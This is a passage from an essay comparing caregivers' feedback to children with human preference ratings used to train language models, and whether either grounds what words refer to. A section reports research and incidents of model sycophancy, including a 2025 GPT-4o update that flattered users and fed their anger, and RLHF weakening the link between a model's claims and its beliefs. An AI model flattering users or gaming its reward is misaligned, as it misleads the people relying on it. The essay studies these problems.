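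Seedhouse makes a more basic criticism of Brown and Hanlon's method. They looked for disapproval by searching for a few phrases such as "No" and "That's wrong", but adults can correct a child without using any of them. Seedhouse reread two hours of Adam's transcripts, from age three years and four months, and found five clear cases in which an adult reworded an ungrammatical sentence and Adam then used the better form. But the adults left the vast majority of his ungrammatical sentences uncorrected.

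None of this undermines the finding about truth, which Seedhouse accepts. He explains it by saying that adults and children talk mostly to communicate, so an adult has to work out what the child means and respond to that, and deals with grammar in passing, if at all. On this explanation, Adam's mother was just having a conversation with him about television when she told him he was wrong about Tuesday, not following a teaching method.

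Caregivers act on what children tell them, which gives them the reason to care about truth that Skinner pointed to and that raters usually lack. If a child says that her shoes are in the garden, her father will look for them there. The woman who rates the answers about Crécy doesn't have to act on the date, so she needs some other reason to care about its accuracy, such as professional pride or an instruction from her employer.

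### Peas, "please" and monsters

Much of what caregivers approve of is neither true nor false. Demetras and colleagues did not count approval of a child's behaviour as feedback on her speech, and the word they most often had to leave out was "good". This was sensible in a study of language, but it means that judgments about truth dominated only after the researchers had removed the other praise. The child has to separate the two kinds of praise herself, though she may hear "Good girl!" for finishing her peas and again a minute later for saying "cow".

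Adults also praise effort. A parent who says "Well done!" when a child first says something like "effant" for an elephant is pleased that she tried, and would probably have been just as pleased if she had used the word for the wrong animal.

Approval of politeness can work against truth. In Demetras and colleagues' study, the only explicit verdict unrelated to meaning or truth was a mother's approval of her child's "please". This didn't reward a falsehood, because "please" makes no claim. But the same parents may later encourage a child to tell her grandmother that she loves a jumper she has already said she hates.

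Pretend play is a clearer case of adults welcoming false statements. In the transcript that Seedhouse reread, Adam announces that he is a monster. His mother asks what kind, suggests a sea-green one, and then says that she is a monster too. In the same two hours, he asks her whether something is a toy, and she tells him that it is a real shell. To learn about the world from her responses, Adam had to know when they were playing, as most children his age do. Pretence also has its own rules. Once they have settled that the monster is sea green, calling it pink would be a mistake within the game.

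When caregivers explicitly judge a child's statements, their verdicts therefore seem to match the truth fairly closely, at least in the families studied. Their other approval depends on truth only loosely or not at all. The families were few and mostly well educated. Tseltal adults, who speak to infants mainly to manage them, may give much less feedback about truth, yet their children still learn to talk.

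### What developers want from a rating

Raters judge answers according to instructions. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it told raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", according to Coyne. Ouyang and colleagues, who described the project in 2022, reported that they prioritized helpfulness when collecting training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Anthropic's researchers reported the same year that they mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

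Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear what they want from a rater's judgment, and distinguishes three roles that she might have:

- **Extending the designers' judgment.** The rater answers as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. OpenAI's researchers said openly that they were training InstructGPT to fit their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with them.
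- **Giving evidence.** The rater's judgment is a reason to believe something. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people would find a song lyric offensive.
- **Exercising authority.** Raters settle a question because they represent the public, much as a small legislature would. They don't have to claim that their answer is the correct one.

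Only a rater who gives evidence is supposed to find out what is true, and when her evidence is about a community's opinions, that means finding out people's attitudes. If designers want true answers, Coyne thinks they should choose raters who are good at judging what is true rather than at guessing what the designers would say. Even then, truth matters for the votes only because the designers want true answers.

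Coyne thinks developers should sometimes give raters authority even on questions that have a factual answer. His example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to take a stance. Raters' votes on that choice could teach a model when to decline to answer, but they would not be evidence about who won.

A single vote can also mix the roles. A rater told to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers may not know whether to apply company policy, her own standards or the public's. Coyne suggests that this uncertainty is one reason raters so often disagree. It also makes their votes hard to interpret. If a rater marks one answer about the Battle of Crécy as slightly better, we can't tell whether she was judging the date, the prose or what her employer would like.

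Coyne's remedy is to collect a separate rating for each quality, with different raters and instructions for each. If raters chosen for their knowledge of the subject judged only factual accuracy, their ratings would be much closer to Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplified case, in which judges rank answers only by truth.

Caregivers, too, both provide evidence and exercise authority. "That's a cow" is evidence about the animal and about how English speakers use the word. A mother who insists on "please" is closer to exercising authority, on behalf of other people the child will ask for things. Children seem to cope with this mixture, perhaps because they can usually tell from the situation which kind of response they are getting.

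### What ratings reward anyway

Raters also reward qualities they weren't asked to reward. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues examined pairs of answers that people had already rated for Anthropic. They compared the answers in each pair on features such as truthfulness, authoritative tone and agreement with the user's existing beliefs, then calculated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors, and raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so agreement and truthfulness were each small influences among many.

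Confidence is more troubling because it can change what raters think is true. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers more or less assertively and asked people to mark the errors. The style affected how many factual errors people saw. A rater who tries to reward accuracy may therefore end up rewarding confidence. Length matters as well. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward based only on answer length, and this reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF produced over models without it.

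The models in these studies are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Liang and colleagues, takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true. The paper measures this indifference by comparing a model's claims with the probabilities the model internally assigns to them. The score is highest when the two are unrelated, and RLHF raised it. Training a model on the answers people thought were better can therefore weaken the link between what it claims and what it internally rates as likely.

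The best-known case involved ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version was strikingly eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

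OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second statement, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This had weakened the company's main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Some people who tested the model before its release felt that something was slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but they had been asked to concentrate on tone and style. OpenAI released the new version after users in trials liked it.

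This is good evidence that approval can make a model less truthful, but a thumbs-up differs from an ordinary preference rating in two ways. It rates a single answer, whereas a preference rating compares two. It also comes from the user, who is the one being flattered. A paid rater often judges an answer to someone else's question, and may enjoy agreement less when it is with that person rather than with her.

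OpenAI's account also partly supports the other side, since its main reward had apparently been discouraging sycophancy until users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings diluted its influence. ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes the company's list of what its rewards take into account, which includes whether answers are correct, whether they are safe, and whether users like them. In April 2025, whether users liked the answers counted for too much.

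Nor do ratings explain all of a model's tact. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, gave models short stories in which somebody bakes a cake, gives a recital or makes a painting, and a friend has to comment. The story gives the friend's real opinion as a number of stars, and the model chooses what the friend would say from eight options, such as "terrible", "not bad" and "amazing". Murthy and colleagues then fitted the choices to a formula from research on human politeness:

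U = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation

U is the value of a remark to the speaker. Information is how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, kindness is how good it will make the listener feel, and self-presentation is how well it shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be known for. The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ are estimates of how much the speaker cares about each. People trade off these goals when they call a friend's lumpy cake "not bad", and so do parents when they admire a scribble.

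Models trained to reason at length put more weight on information than on kindness. In smaller open models, the weight given to each changed most in the first quarter of preference training. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of ratings or training method (DPO or reinforcement learning). But the comparison can't establish how much ratings affect how far a model puts kindness before truth. The starting models had already been through their developers' own preference training, so the differences between them could come from pre-training or from earlier ratings. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same ready-made reward model also scored the answers whichever set of ratings was in use.

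### Whether the target is decisive

A difference in what caregivers and raters approve of would be decisive only if it were real, relevant to grounding and without clear counterexamples. The difference is real, but one of degree. Parents' explicit judgments of statements seem to follow truth more closely than raters' votes do, but those judgments are a small part of parents' approval, and raters also give some weight to truth.

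What raters approve of also matters, at least on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, as the case of the talkative rater who praised right and wrong dates alike showed. But the theory requires only that truth influenced the votes enough to explain why the state survived, even if most votes didn't follow it. A few careful raters might be enough for that if the others' preferences had nothing to do with dates.

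The claim fails because a child's words can be grounded without truthful approval from a caregiver. The girl with the blindfolded father could still learn "cow" from other people, although his approval carried no information about animals. The same would be true if a grandmother could see the animals but said "Clever girl!" whatever the child called them. The lack of truthful approval therefore can't be what leaves a model's words ungrounded.

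Developers can also change what raters reward by rewriting the instructions, choosing different raters or giving one kind of vote less weight, as OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed. A difference that depends on these choices can't separate children from models in general. It may still count against a particular model on a particular subject, if its raters rewarded agreement on that subject regardless of the facts.

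## How much feedback arrives, and how soon

Accurate feedback is little use to a learner who rarely gets it, or who has forgotten what she said by the time it arrives. The girl at the fence hears her father's answer within seconds, and she will hear many thousands more over the next few years. The rater's votes reach the developers in weekly batches, and the rater may never see another question about the Battle of Crécy.

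### Counting verdicts

*Mothers provide differential feedback to infants' prelinguistic sounds* (Gros-Louis and colleagues, 2006) reports that mothers playing with their babies answered over 70 percent of the babies' sounds. These mothers had set time aside to play, so the rate is probably lower on an ordinary busy morning.

Adults' replies also depend on the kind of sound the child makes. Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2022), in *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, analysed 367,774 exchanges involving 326 English-speaking children between ten months and four years old. Adults were 13 percentage points more likely to reply within a second to words or babble than to crying, laughing and other noises. The earlier study they were repeating with new data had found a gap of 6.5 points. The larger figure is less certain because transcribers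 probably left out some of the cries.

The best-known counts of praise and scolding come from Betty Hart and Todd Risley's *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children* (1995). They visited 42 families in Kansas for an hour a month until the children were three. These are their hourly averages:

| Families | Words said to the child | Affirmations | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
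| Professional | 2,153 | 32 | 5 |
| Working-class | 1,251 | 12 | 7 |
| On welfare | 616 | 5 | 11 |

Only six of the families were on welfare, and the observer in the room may have changed how people talked, perhaps more in some homes than in others. When Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2019) studied five other American communities, they did not find the same gap in words between richer and poorer families, and families of the same class varied widely. Their criticism concerns words, not praise, but it is a good reason to treat the figures in all three rows as rough. Many of the verdicts, such as "Stop that", also had nothing to do with language.

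Lambert names two collections from the chipmaker Nvidia as the largest recent sets of human preferences released for training models. HelpSteer2-Preference has fewer than 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer3-Preference has just over 40,000. Companies can collect far more for their own use. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. Figures for the newest models are hard to find, and Lambert describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the training process.

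To compare these with a child's total, suppose she is awake and in company for ten hours a day, Hart and Risley's rates hold for two years, and every affirmation or prohibition counts as one piece of feedback. She would receive about 120,000 pieces of feedback at the rate for families on welfare and 270,000 at the rate for professional families. If only a tenth of them concerned what she said, the range would be 12,000 to 27,000. The estimate leaves out smiles, recasts and granted requests, which would raise the total. It also assumes that families talk as much without an observer as with one, and the total would be lower if they talk less. Even so, the child's total falls well within the range for preference datasets, so the claim that children get vastly more feedback than models looks doubtful.

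The child's feedback may be more concentrated, though. In one afternoon at a farm, she could hear a dozen times whether she had used "cow" correctly. The 40,000 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference cover programming, science, many languages and general questions, and quite possibly none of them mentions Crécy.

Children and models differ much more in how much language they take in for each verdict. Hart and Risley's figures work out at one verdict for every 40 to 65 words said to the child. Meta pre-trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 1.4 million for each comparison. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues find it striking that so little feedback could partly override patterns a model had learned from so much text. The model's training on instructions may explain part of the result in their own comparison, but a small share of the training can evidently have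 a large effect.

### Turning a few ratings into many rewards

A model can also receive far more rewards than there are human ratings, because a reward model can score as many answers as the developers have the computing power to generate. Liu and colleagues, who trained small language models on caregiver feedback, ran up to 6,000 rounds of training with 1,024 utterances in each. One model could receive about 6.1 million rewards in roughly six hours on a single graphics processor. A child who heard 37 verdicts an hour for ten hours a day would need about 45 years to hear as many.

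All of those scores depend on what the reward model learned from one fixed set of recorded conversations, so the extra millions contain no new evidence from caregivers. The same is true of preference ratings. If no rater compared two dates for the Battle of Crécy, the reward model may still score 1346 above 1356, but only because of how the answers are written or something it learned in pre-training. Mistakes in the ratings also spread, because a reward model that has picked up raters' liking for confident answers will apply it to every answer it scores.

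Liu and colleagues also trained some models with an artificial reward for grammatical sentences, using the same procedure and limit on training rounds as for the caregiver rewards. The artificial reward improved results on two tests in which a model has to prefer a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one, while none of the caregiver rewards did so reliably. The comparison favours the artificial reward, which was trained on the same collections of sentences that the tests use. But it suggests that the models trained on caregiver feedback were limited by what their rewards measured, and that more of the same rewards would have helped little.

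### Marcus's 85 repetitions

Parents seldom say outright that a child's sentence is ungrammatical, but they ask "What?" or repeat the sentence more often after some kinds of error. Psychologists call this noisy feedback, because the same responses also follow grammatical sentences. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain from such feedback that it was ungrammatical.

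An invented example shows why the number is so high. Suppose a mother asks "What?" after 35 percent of ungrammatical sentences and 15 percent of grammatical ones. One "What?" is weak evidence, since it only a little more than doubles the odds that the sentence is ungrammatical. To do better, the child has to say the sentence *n* times and count how often her mother asks "What?" She should expect to hear it about 0.35*n* times if the sentence is ungrammatical and 0.15*n* times if it is grammatical. Random variation in the count grows with the square root of *n*, so the two cases separate only slowly. To be wrong at most one time in a hundred, she has to say the sentence a little over 90 times.

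Marcus also objected that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error, so it can't be what every child relies on. He added that some of the apparent feedback may be an artefact of how researchers sort parents' replies. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so the children's sentences they repeat exactly will usually be grammatical, even if the parents pay no attention to grammar.

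The figure of 85 holds if the child treats every sentence as a separate question. If she treats "he goed", "she goed" and "Daddy goed" as one pattern, she can combine the replies to all of them. A reward model does something similar when it learns from many children's conversations at once. Liu and colleagues rewarded models for avoiding utterances likely to draw a clarification request, which raised the estimated chance of a grammatical sentence by three to five percentage points. Rewarding utterances likely to draw an "okay" or a "yeah" had no reliable effect. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* also reports more grammatical speech after training on clarification requests.

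Noisy feedback can therefore teach a learner something even when nothing is repeated 85 times. But neither study found an improvement on the tests of grammatical knowledge, so the models may only have learned to produce sentences that are hard to get wrong. One of Liu and colleagues' models, trained on a different caregiver reward, produced short sentences such as "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey".

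A child also has evidence that doesn't depend on a reply. Ramscar (2013) answers Marcus by arguing that children learn when something they expect fails to happen. A child who expects adults to say "mouses" and keeps hearing "mice" has evidence against "mouses", even if nobody corrects her. Pre-training works in much the same way, since the model predicts the next token and adjusts when a different one appears.

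Marcus was writing about grammar, and the problem is less serious for names. When her father says "That's a cow," the girl can tell that he heard her and is correcting the word, so she doesn't need to repeat the mistake 84 more times to learn that it was one. If feedback helps at all to connect words to things, parents' explicit judgments about meaning are better suited to it than the puzzled replies in Marcus's calculation.

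### Smiles out of step

Two experiments with babies separate the amount of feedback from its timing. Goldstein, King and West (2003) invited mothers and their eight-month-olds to a playroom. The 30 mothers were split into two groups of 15, according to KSL, a Utah broadcaster. Scientific American's *Vocal Learning Similar in Humans, Birds* adds that the mothers varied whether they smiled at or touched the baby, but not how they talked. In one group, each mother responded as soon as her baby made a sound. In the other, each mother gave the same kinds of response on a schedule copied from a mother in the first group, so her baby got as many smiles and touches, but at moments unrelated to its own babbling.

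Only the babies whose mothers timed their responses to the babies' babbling began to make more mature, speech-like sounds, and they kept making them after the mothers stopped timing their responses this way. The other babies got just as much attention, so the improvement must have depended on the timing of that attention.

Goldstein and Schwade (2008) tested the same idea with speech. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes how mothers responded to their nine-month-olds' babbling with either a clear vowel or a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Babies who heard vowels produced more vowels, and those who heard words produced more consonant-vowel syllables. Babies who heard responses that were not timed to their babbling did not learn the patterns. Those who did learn picked up the general pattern of their mother's sounds without copying her specific words.

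These experiments are well designed, but they concern how babies come to make certain sounds, and none of the babies was using those sounds to talk about anything. The experiments also leave it unclear whether a baby needs a fast response or only one that depends on what she did. The two are hard to separate because, by the time a late smile arrives, the baby has kicked, looked away and made other noises, so she can't tell whether the smile was a response to anything she did.

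Parents of older children still seem to react quickly to more advanced speech. Elmlinger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Parents' neural dynamics in response to their children's speech*, used light sensors on the head to record parents' brain activity while they talked with their two- and three-year-olds. The parents' brains responded rapidly when a child put several words together, compared with when she babbled. The child can learn only from what the parent then does, so the brain response alone isn't yet feedback.

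In everyday conversation, the immediate effect of a fast reply looks small. Nikolaus and colleagues found that after a child said something speech-like, her next utterance was about one percentage point more likely to be speech-like if an adult had replied within a second. The earlier study found 3.6 points. Small effects could add up over many thousands of exchanges, but neither figure measures whether they do.

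### Corrections that last

In *The Contrast Theory of negative input* (1997), Matthew Saxton argued that correcting a child's grammar works because the right form comes straight after the wrong one, so the child notices the contrast. He taught six invented verbs with irregular past tenses to 36 children, who were about five years old on average. The children used the right form more often, and persisted with fewer errors, when an adult had supplied it in response to their own mistake than when they had only heard it used.

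Saxton, Backley and Gallaway (2005), in *Negative input for grammatical errors*, looked for lasting effects of correction. They recorded 12 two-year-olds in ordinary conversation for two hours, then did the same 12 weeks later. For three of the 13 kinds of error they studied, correction at the first session went with improvement by the second. Hearing the right form when the child had made no mistake did not go with improvement. This is modest evidence that correction has lasting effects, since parents who correct more may also differ in other ways, and ten kinds of error showed no benefit.

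In this study, 12 weeks passed between the correction and the later recording, but the corrections were as prompt as they usually are in conversation. Saxton's work is therefore evidence that a prompt correction can have lasting effects, but it doesn't show how a child would do if a parent waited a week to correct her.

It also matters how much a learner already knows when feedback begins. In a simulation, Nikolaus and Fourtassi trained a model to describe clip-art scenes of two children, Jenny and Mike. The model could learn by matching pictures with captions, or by producing its own sentences and getting a reward for how closely they resembled people's descriptions. They then tested whether it could choose the sentence that fitted a picture, where guessing would be right half the time:

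| Order of training | Average score | Score on verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 74% | 55% |
| Captions and feedback mixed from the start | 51% | 50% |
| Captions first, then feedback only | 78% | 77% |
| Captions first, then both in alternation | 79% | 73% |

Feedback was useless to a model that could not yet produce sensible sentences, but a first stage with only five percent of the captions was enough to make a large difference. Liu and colleagues likewise got erratic results from models pre-trained on 100,000 words and much steadier ones from models pre-trained on a million. When the second stage used feedback alone, the model began to produce short sentences mostly about Jenny, which earned good rewards, and became worse at telling the two children apart.

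Children and language models both take in language before they get feedback on what they produce. Babies listen for most of a year before they say a word that anyone could correct, and developers do preference training after pre-training. Nikolaus and Fourtassi's simulation rewarded sentences according to a fixed set of good descriptions, which is much cleaner feedback than any child or chatbot gets. Its exact scores therefore matter less than the order of learning that worked.

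### Ratings before consequences

A rater judges an answer after the model has finished writing it but usually before anyone has acted on it. If a chatbot recommends a television, the rater rates the recommendation before the customer has bought the set and found that it lacks the feature she wanted. The rating depends on the rater's guess about how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by sounding sure.

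In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues, who also wrote *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The evaluator sees a plausible simulation of the advice's consequences before rating it. They tested the method on chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using both reinforcement learning and DPO. During training, language models played the people seeking advice.

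Training on immediate ratings made the simulated customers more satisfied with the advice, but their choices served them less well. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome largely corrected this, and the resulting models also did better in a study with human participants. These models scored better on general tests of truthfulness too, although they were trained on only one kind of advice.

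The gain came from what evaluators knew when they rated. Liang and colleagues also argue mathematically that hindsight can help even when the model being trained simulates the outcomes, because the rating no longer depends on a prediction that the advice has distorted. The practical value of this result probably depends on how realistic the simulations are. A simulated customer can discover a missing feature only if the simulation keeps track of which televisions have it. An answer about the date of the Battle of Crécy may have no consequences to simulate outside an exam.

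### Keeping track of what earned the reward

A child who gets a late response has to work out which of her actions prompted it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder for a baby as the delay grows, because she keeps doing new things and forgetting earlier ones.

The software that trains a language model stores the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice together, so even if the choice arrives six weeks late, the record shows which answer won. The DPO formula includes both answers but not the time of the choice. A choice can therefore depend entirely on what the model wrote even if it comes much later, whereas a baby needs a quick response to detect that the response depends on what the baby did. In the playroom experiment, the babies learned nothing from smiles that were unconnected to their own sounds, but a late choice is still connected to the answers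 it compares.

Delay makes ratings less useful to developers because the model changes in the meantime. Lambert explains that ratings work best on answers from the current model or a closely related one, since each model writes differently. A late batch may correct faults that the model no longer has, much as a parent might correct "goed" in a child who has been saying "went" for a month. This is one reason developers collect ratings in rounds, as Meta did in 14 stages for Llama 2. A typical contract runs for about six weeks, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches for poor quality.

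### Whether either difference bears on aboutness

More feedback, given sooner, can help someone learn, but it is harder to see how it could determine what her words refer to. A girl whose father told her only on Sundays whether she had used words correctly would still mean cows by "cow". Tseltal infants learn names for things from adults who seldom speak to them.

In Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the amount of feedback matters little. A few votes that follow the facts may be enough to ground a state. But if there were no votes on a subject, preference training can't have kept anything because it was right about that subject. Preference datasets are small compared with everything people ask about, so most individual facts must have received no votes, very likely including the date of the Battle of Crécy.

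A defender can reply that training works on general abilities. Votes on the dates of Hastings and Agincourt might strengthen whatever the model uses to recall the dates of battles, which would then have the function of getting the date of Crécy right too. Similarly, edge detectors in the visual cortex have the function of detecting the edge of a table, although they evolved long before there were tables. It is hard to say how far such a function extends, for instance whether votes about medieval battles also give the model the function of getting the dose of a medicine right. But the same difficulty arises for children. Nobody will ever correct the girl on most of the words she learns, so if a function covered only the cases that earned approval, much of her vocabulary would be in doubt too.

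Delay has no comparable role in the theory, and it can improve the connection between feedback and the facts by giving the evaluator time to check them. If a girl says her shoes are in the garden, a father who goes to look answers several minutes later than one who thanks her at once, but his answer depends on where the shoes are.

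## What one piece of feedback can say

A caregiver can tell a child what they have found out, while a rater can usually mark only which of two answers is better. A father who has gone to look can tell his daughter that her shoes are under the garden bench. When a rater looks up the year of the Battle of Crécy, the model usually receives only her preference, not the year she found. Critics of the tu quoque reply could argue that this is the difference that matters.

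### How much a choice conveys

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. If A scores one point more than B, the probability that she chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, and with a gap of three points it is 0.95. Developers know the choices but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. DPO uses the same formula without a reward model. To score an answer, it divides the probability that the model now gives that answer by the probability when this training began, takes the logarithm,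 and multiplies by the constant β.

The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so no score is a threshold above which answers are true.

Information theorists measure what a message conveys in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities a message can distinguish. A choice between two responses therefore carries at most one bit on average, and less if the choice is predictable, such as 0.84 bits when one response wins 73 percent of the time. A rating on an eight-point scale could carry three bits, but developers who record only the winner keep at most one of them.

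If the girl at the fence knows 64 names for things and has no idea which one fits the animal, "No, that's a cow" gives her six bits of information, because it picks out one name from 64, and 64 is two to the sixth power. A bare "No" would give her only about 0.02 bits, because it would rule out "horse" and leave the other 63. At one bit each, the 40,000 pairs in Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference contain five kilobytes of information about what raters prefer, about as much as two to three typed pages.

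These figures exaggerate the father's advantage, because how much a message tells a learner depends on what the learner already knows. If the girl was hesitating only between "horse" and "cow", his correction gave her one bit, the same amount a rater can give a model. After pre-training, a model may have narrowed the date of Crécy to 1346 or 1356, so a rater's single choice can settle it. A rich reply helps most when the learner knows very little, and developers don't use preference training on models that know so little.

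Bits also measure how many possibilities a message rules out, whether or not the message is correct. A father who mistook the cow for a bison and called it one would still convey six bits.

### Which part was wrong

The credit assignment problem arises within a single utterance as well as between actions. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk." The caregiver says "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk." She found the missing word herself, but the caregiver might equally have said "Hm?" because she had mumbled or a kettle was noisy. Liu and colleagues add that an adult may be reacting to a mispronunciation, or to a word that doesn't fit what is in front of them both. When an adult asks for clarification of a correct sentence, the child may even replace the correct form with an error. Saxton, Houston-Price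 and Dawson (2005) took this possibility into account in *The prompt hypothesis* when they tested whether clarification questions help.

A vote on a long answer is no more specific. Suppose the preferred answer about Crécy gives the right date but says that Edward II led the English, when it was Edward III. DPO works with the probability of the whole answer, the product of the probabilities of its words given the words before them. Raising that probability tends to make both the right date and the wrong king more likely. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since the reward model usually gives one score to an answer of several hundred words. Training can separate the two claims only with votes on other answers.

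The game described earlier, in which one model had to summarize a passage for another, may be an example of this problem. Before training the first model, Stöpler and colleagues checked that the second did worse when it received ungrammatical text, so the reward carried some information about grammar. Training on the reward still didn't improve the first model's grammar, perhaps because a score can depend on grammar without indicating which word to change.

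Recasts are more helpful here because they contain the right form. In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (2003), Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two French. Adults reformulated the children's errors more often than they repeated sentences without errors, and they reformulated mistakes in pronunciation, word endings, word choice and sentence structure at similar rates. Chouinard and Clark argue that the two versions are meant to express the same thing, so the difference in form shows the child where the mistake is. The children often repeated the corrected part in their next turn. They also objected when the adult had misunderstood them, which suggests that they were comparing the two versions. Saxton's contrast theory relies on the same comparison.

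Preference training can use contrast too. If two answers about Crécy are identical up to the year, DPO's adjustments to the words before the year cancel exactly, and the vote acts on the year. The woman's two answers were almost like this, so her vote, though only one bit, was about the date.

### Recognizing a correction

A recast can correct a child only if she realises that it is a correction. Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995) point out in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence* that she has to notice that the adult's sentence is a near copy of her own, take the change as a correction, and work out which of her habits to revise. A recast has no distinctive form that would make it as easy to recognise as "No" or "That's wrong", and parents also rephrase sentences that were fine. In one of the paper's invented exchanges, a child says "He turned the light on" and the parent answers, "Yes,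 he turned on the light." A child who took that as a correction would have a reason to give up a correct sentence, at least until she heard other people use it.

To find out whether recasts work as corrections, Morgan and colleagues studied the recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah. They collected more than 9,000 uses of nouns such as "dog", which in English need a word like "a" or "the" in front of them when they are singular. The children left that word out nearly half the time, and adults sometimes put it back, as when "Sun fall down" drew the reply "The sun fall down?" The mistake became more common after periods with many of these recasts, though it should have become rarer if they were working as corrections. The same was true of errors in questions beginning with words like "what" and "where". Parents may recast most when a child is having most trouble, so the result doesn't mean that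 recasts do harm, but it counts against the view that they correct grammar effectively.

Morgan and colleagues also distinguish between learning a right form and dropping a wrong one. A girl who hears "went" may start using it and still say "goed". Some experiments found that children used the right form more after adults recast what they had said, but the children may have learned an alternative without recognising an error.

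The father's answer at the fence leaves a similar doubt about names. He said "That's a cow. Big cow!" without saying "No", so his daughter could have concluded that the animal was both a horse and a cow, just as it might be both a cow and Daisy. To learn that it isn't a horse, she has to assume that "cow" replaces "horse", because he didn't say so. Children seem to make such assumptions readily.

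### Caregiver feedback as a single number

In *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning*, Bala, Heim and colleagues studied how children learn to ask and answer questions. They distinguish several ways caregivers help, which include reformulating what the child said, affirming it, giving an example and modelling how an adult would ask or answer. They found that the frequency and complexity of this help change as the child develops. Researchers who train language models on caregiver feedback have mostly reduced each such response to one number, so their results indicate how much a learner can get from feedback without its content.

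*Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, by Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi (2026), did this with clarification requests. They trained a program on recorded conversations to predict whether a caregiver would respond to an utterance with something like "Hm?" They then used reinforcement learning to steer a small language model away from utterances that would draw such a response. As with Liu and colleagues' models, the model's sentences became more grammatical, but its scores on standard tests of grammar didn't improve.

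The tests may be part of the reason. In a typical question, the model has to assign a higher probability to "The dogs in the park are jumping" than to "The dog in the park are jumping". Fourtassi reports that at least 40 percent of the errors in children's ungrammatical utterances are omissions of a required word or ending, as in "Need some milk", and that the tests don't concentrate on these errors.

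Liu and colleagues' comparison covered more types of feedback, and for each type a program scored the recorded replies on one feature. The last two columns give the estimated change in the probability that a generated sentence was grammatical, for models pre-trained on one million and ten million words:

| Feedback | What the program measured in the adult's reply | 1 million words | 10 million words |
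|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence pattern | How many pairs of neighbouring word types, such as a pronoun and then a verb, it shared with the child's sentence | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Clarification request | Whether it was one | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Acknowledgement | Words such as "okay", or repetition of the child's words | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Warm reaction | Signs of approval, support and warmth | −0.04 | −0.03 |
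| Staying on topic | How close it was in meaning to the child's sentence | −0.09 | −0.06 |

Liu and colleagues explain the result for sentence patterns by noting that fluent adults are more likely to reuse part of a child's sentence if it was well formed. The reuse is therefore a sign of good grammar, even though nobody intends it as a lesson. Rewarding warm reactions led to longer sentences. Rewarding replies on the same topic led to more content words, such as nouns, and a more varied vocabulary than rewarding the other types of caregiver feedback did.

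These experiments tested grammar, not reference. The reward models scored only the words of an utterance, so "that is a cow" would have earned the same reward whether the child was pointing at a cow or a horse. To see what sentences the trained models would produce, Liu and colleagues gave them only a marker for the start of an utterance. One model produced "there is an elephant", but there was no scene that could make the sentence true or false.

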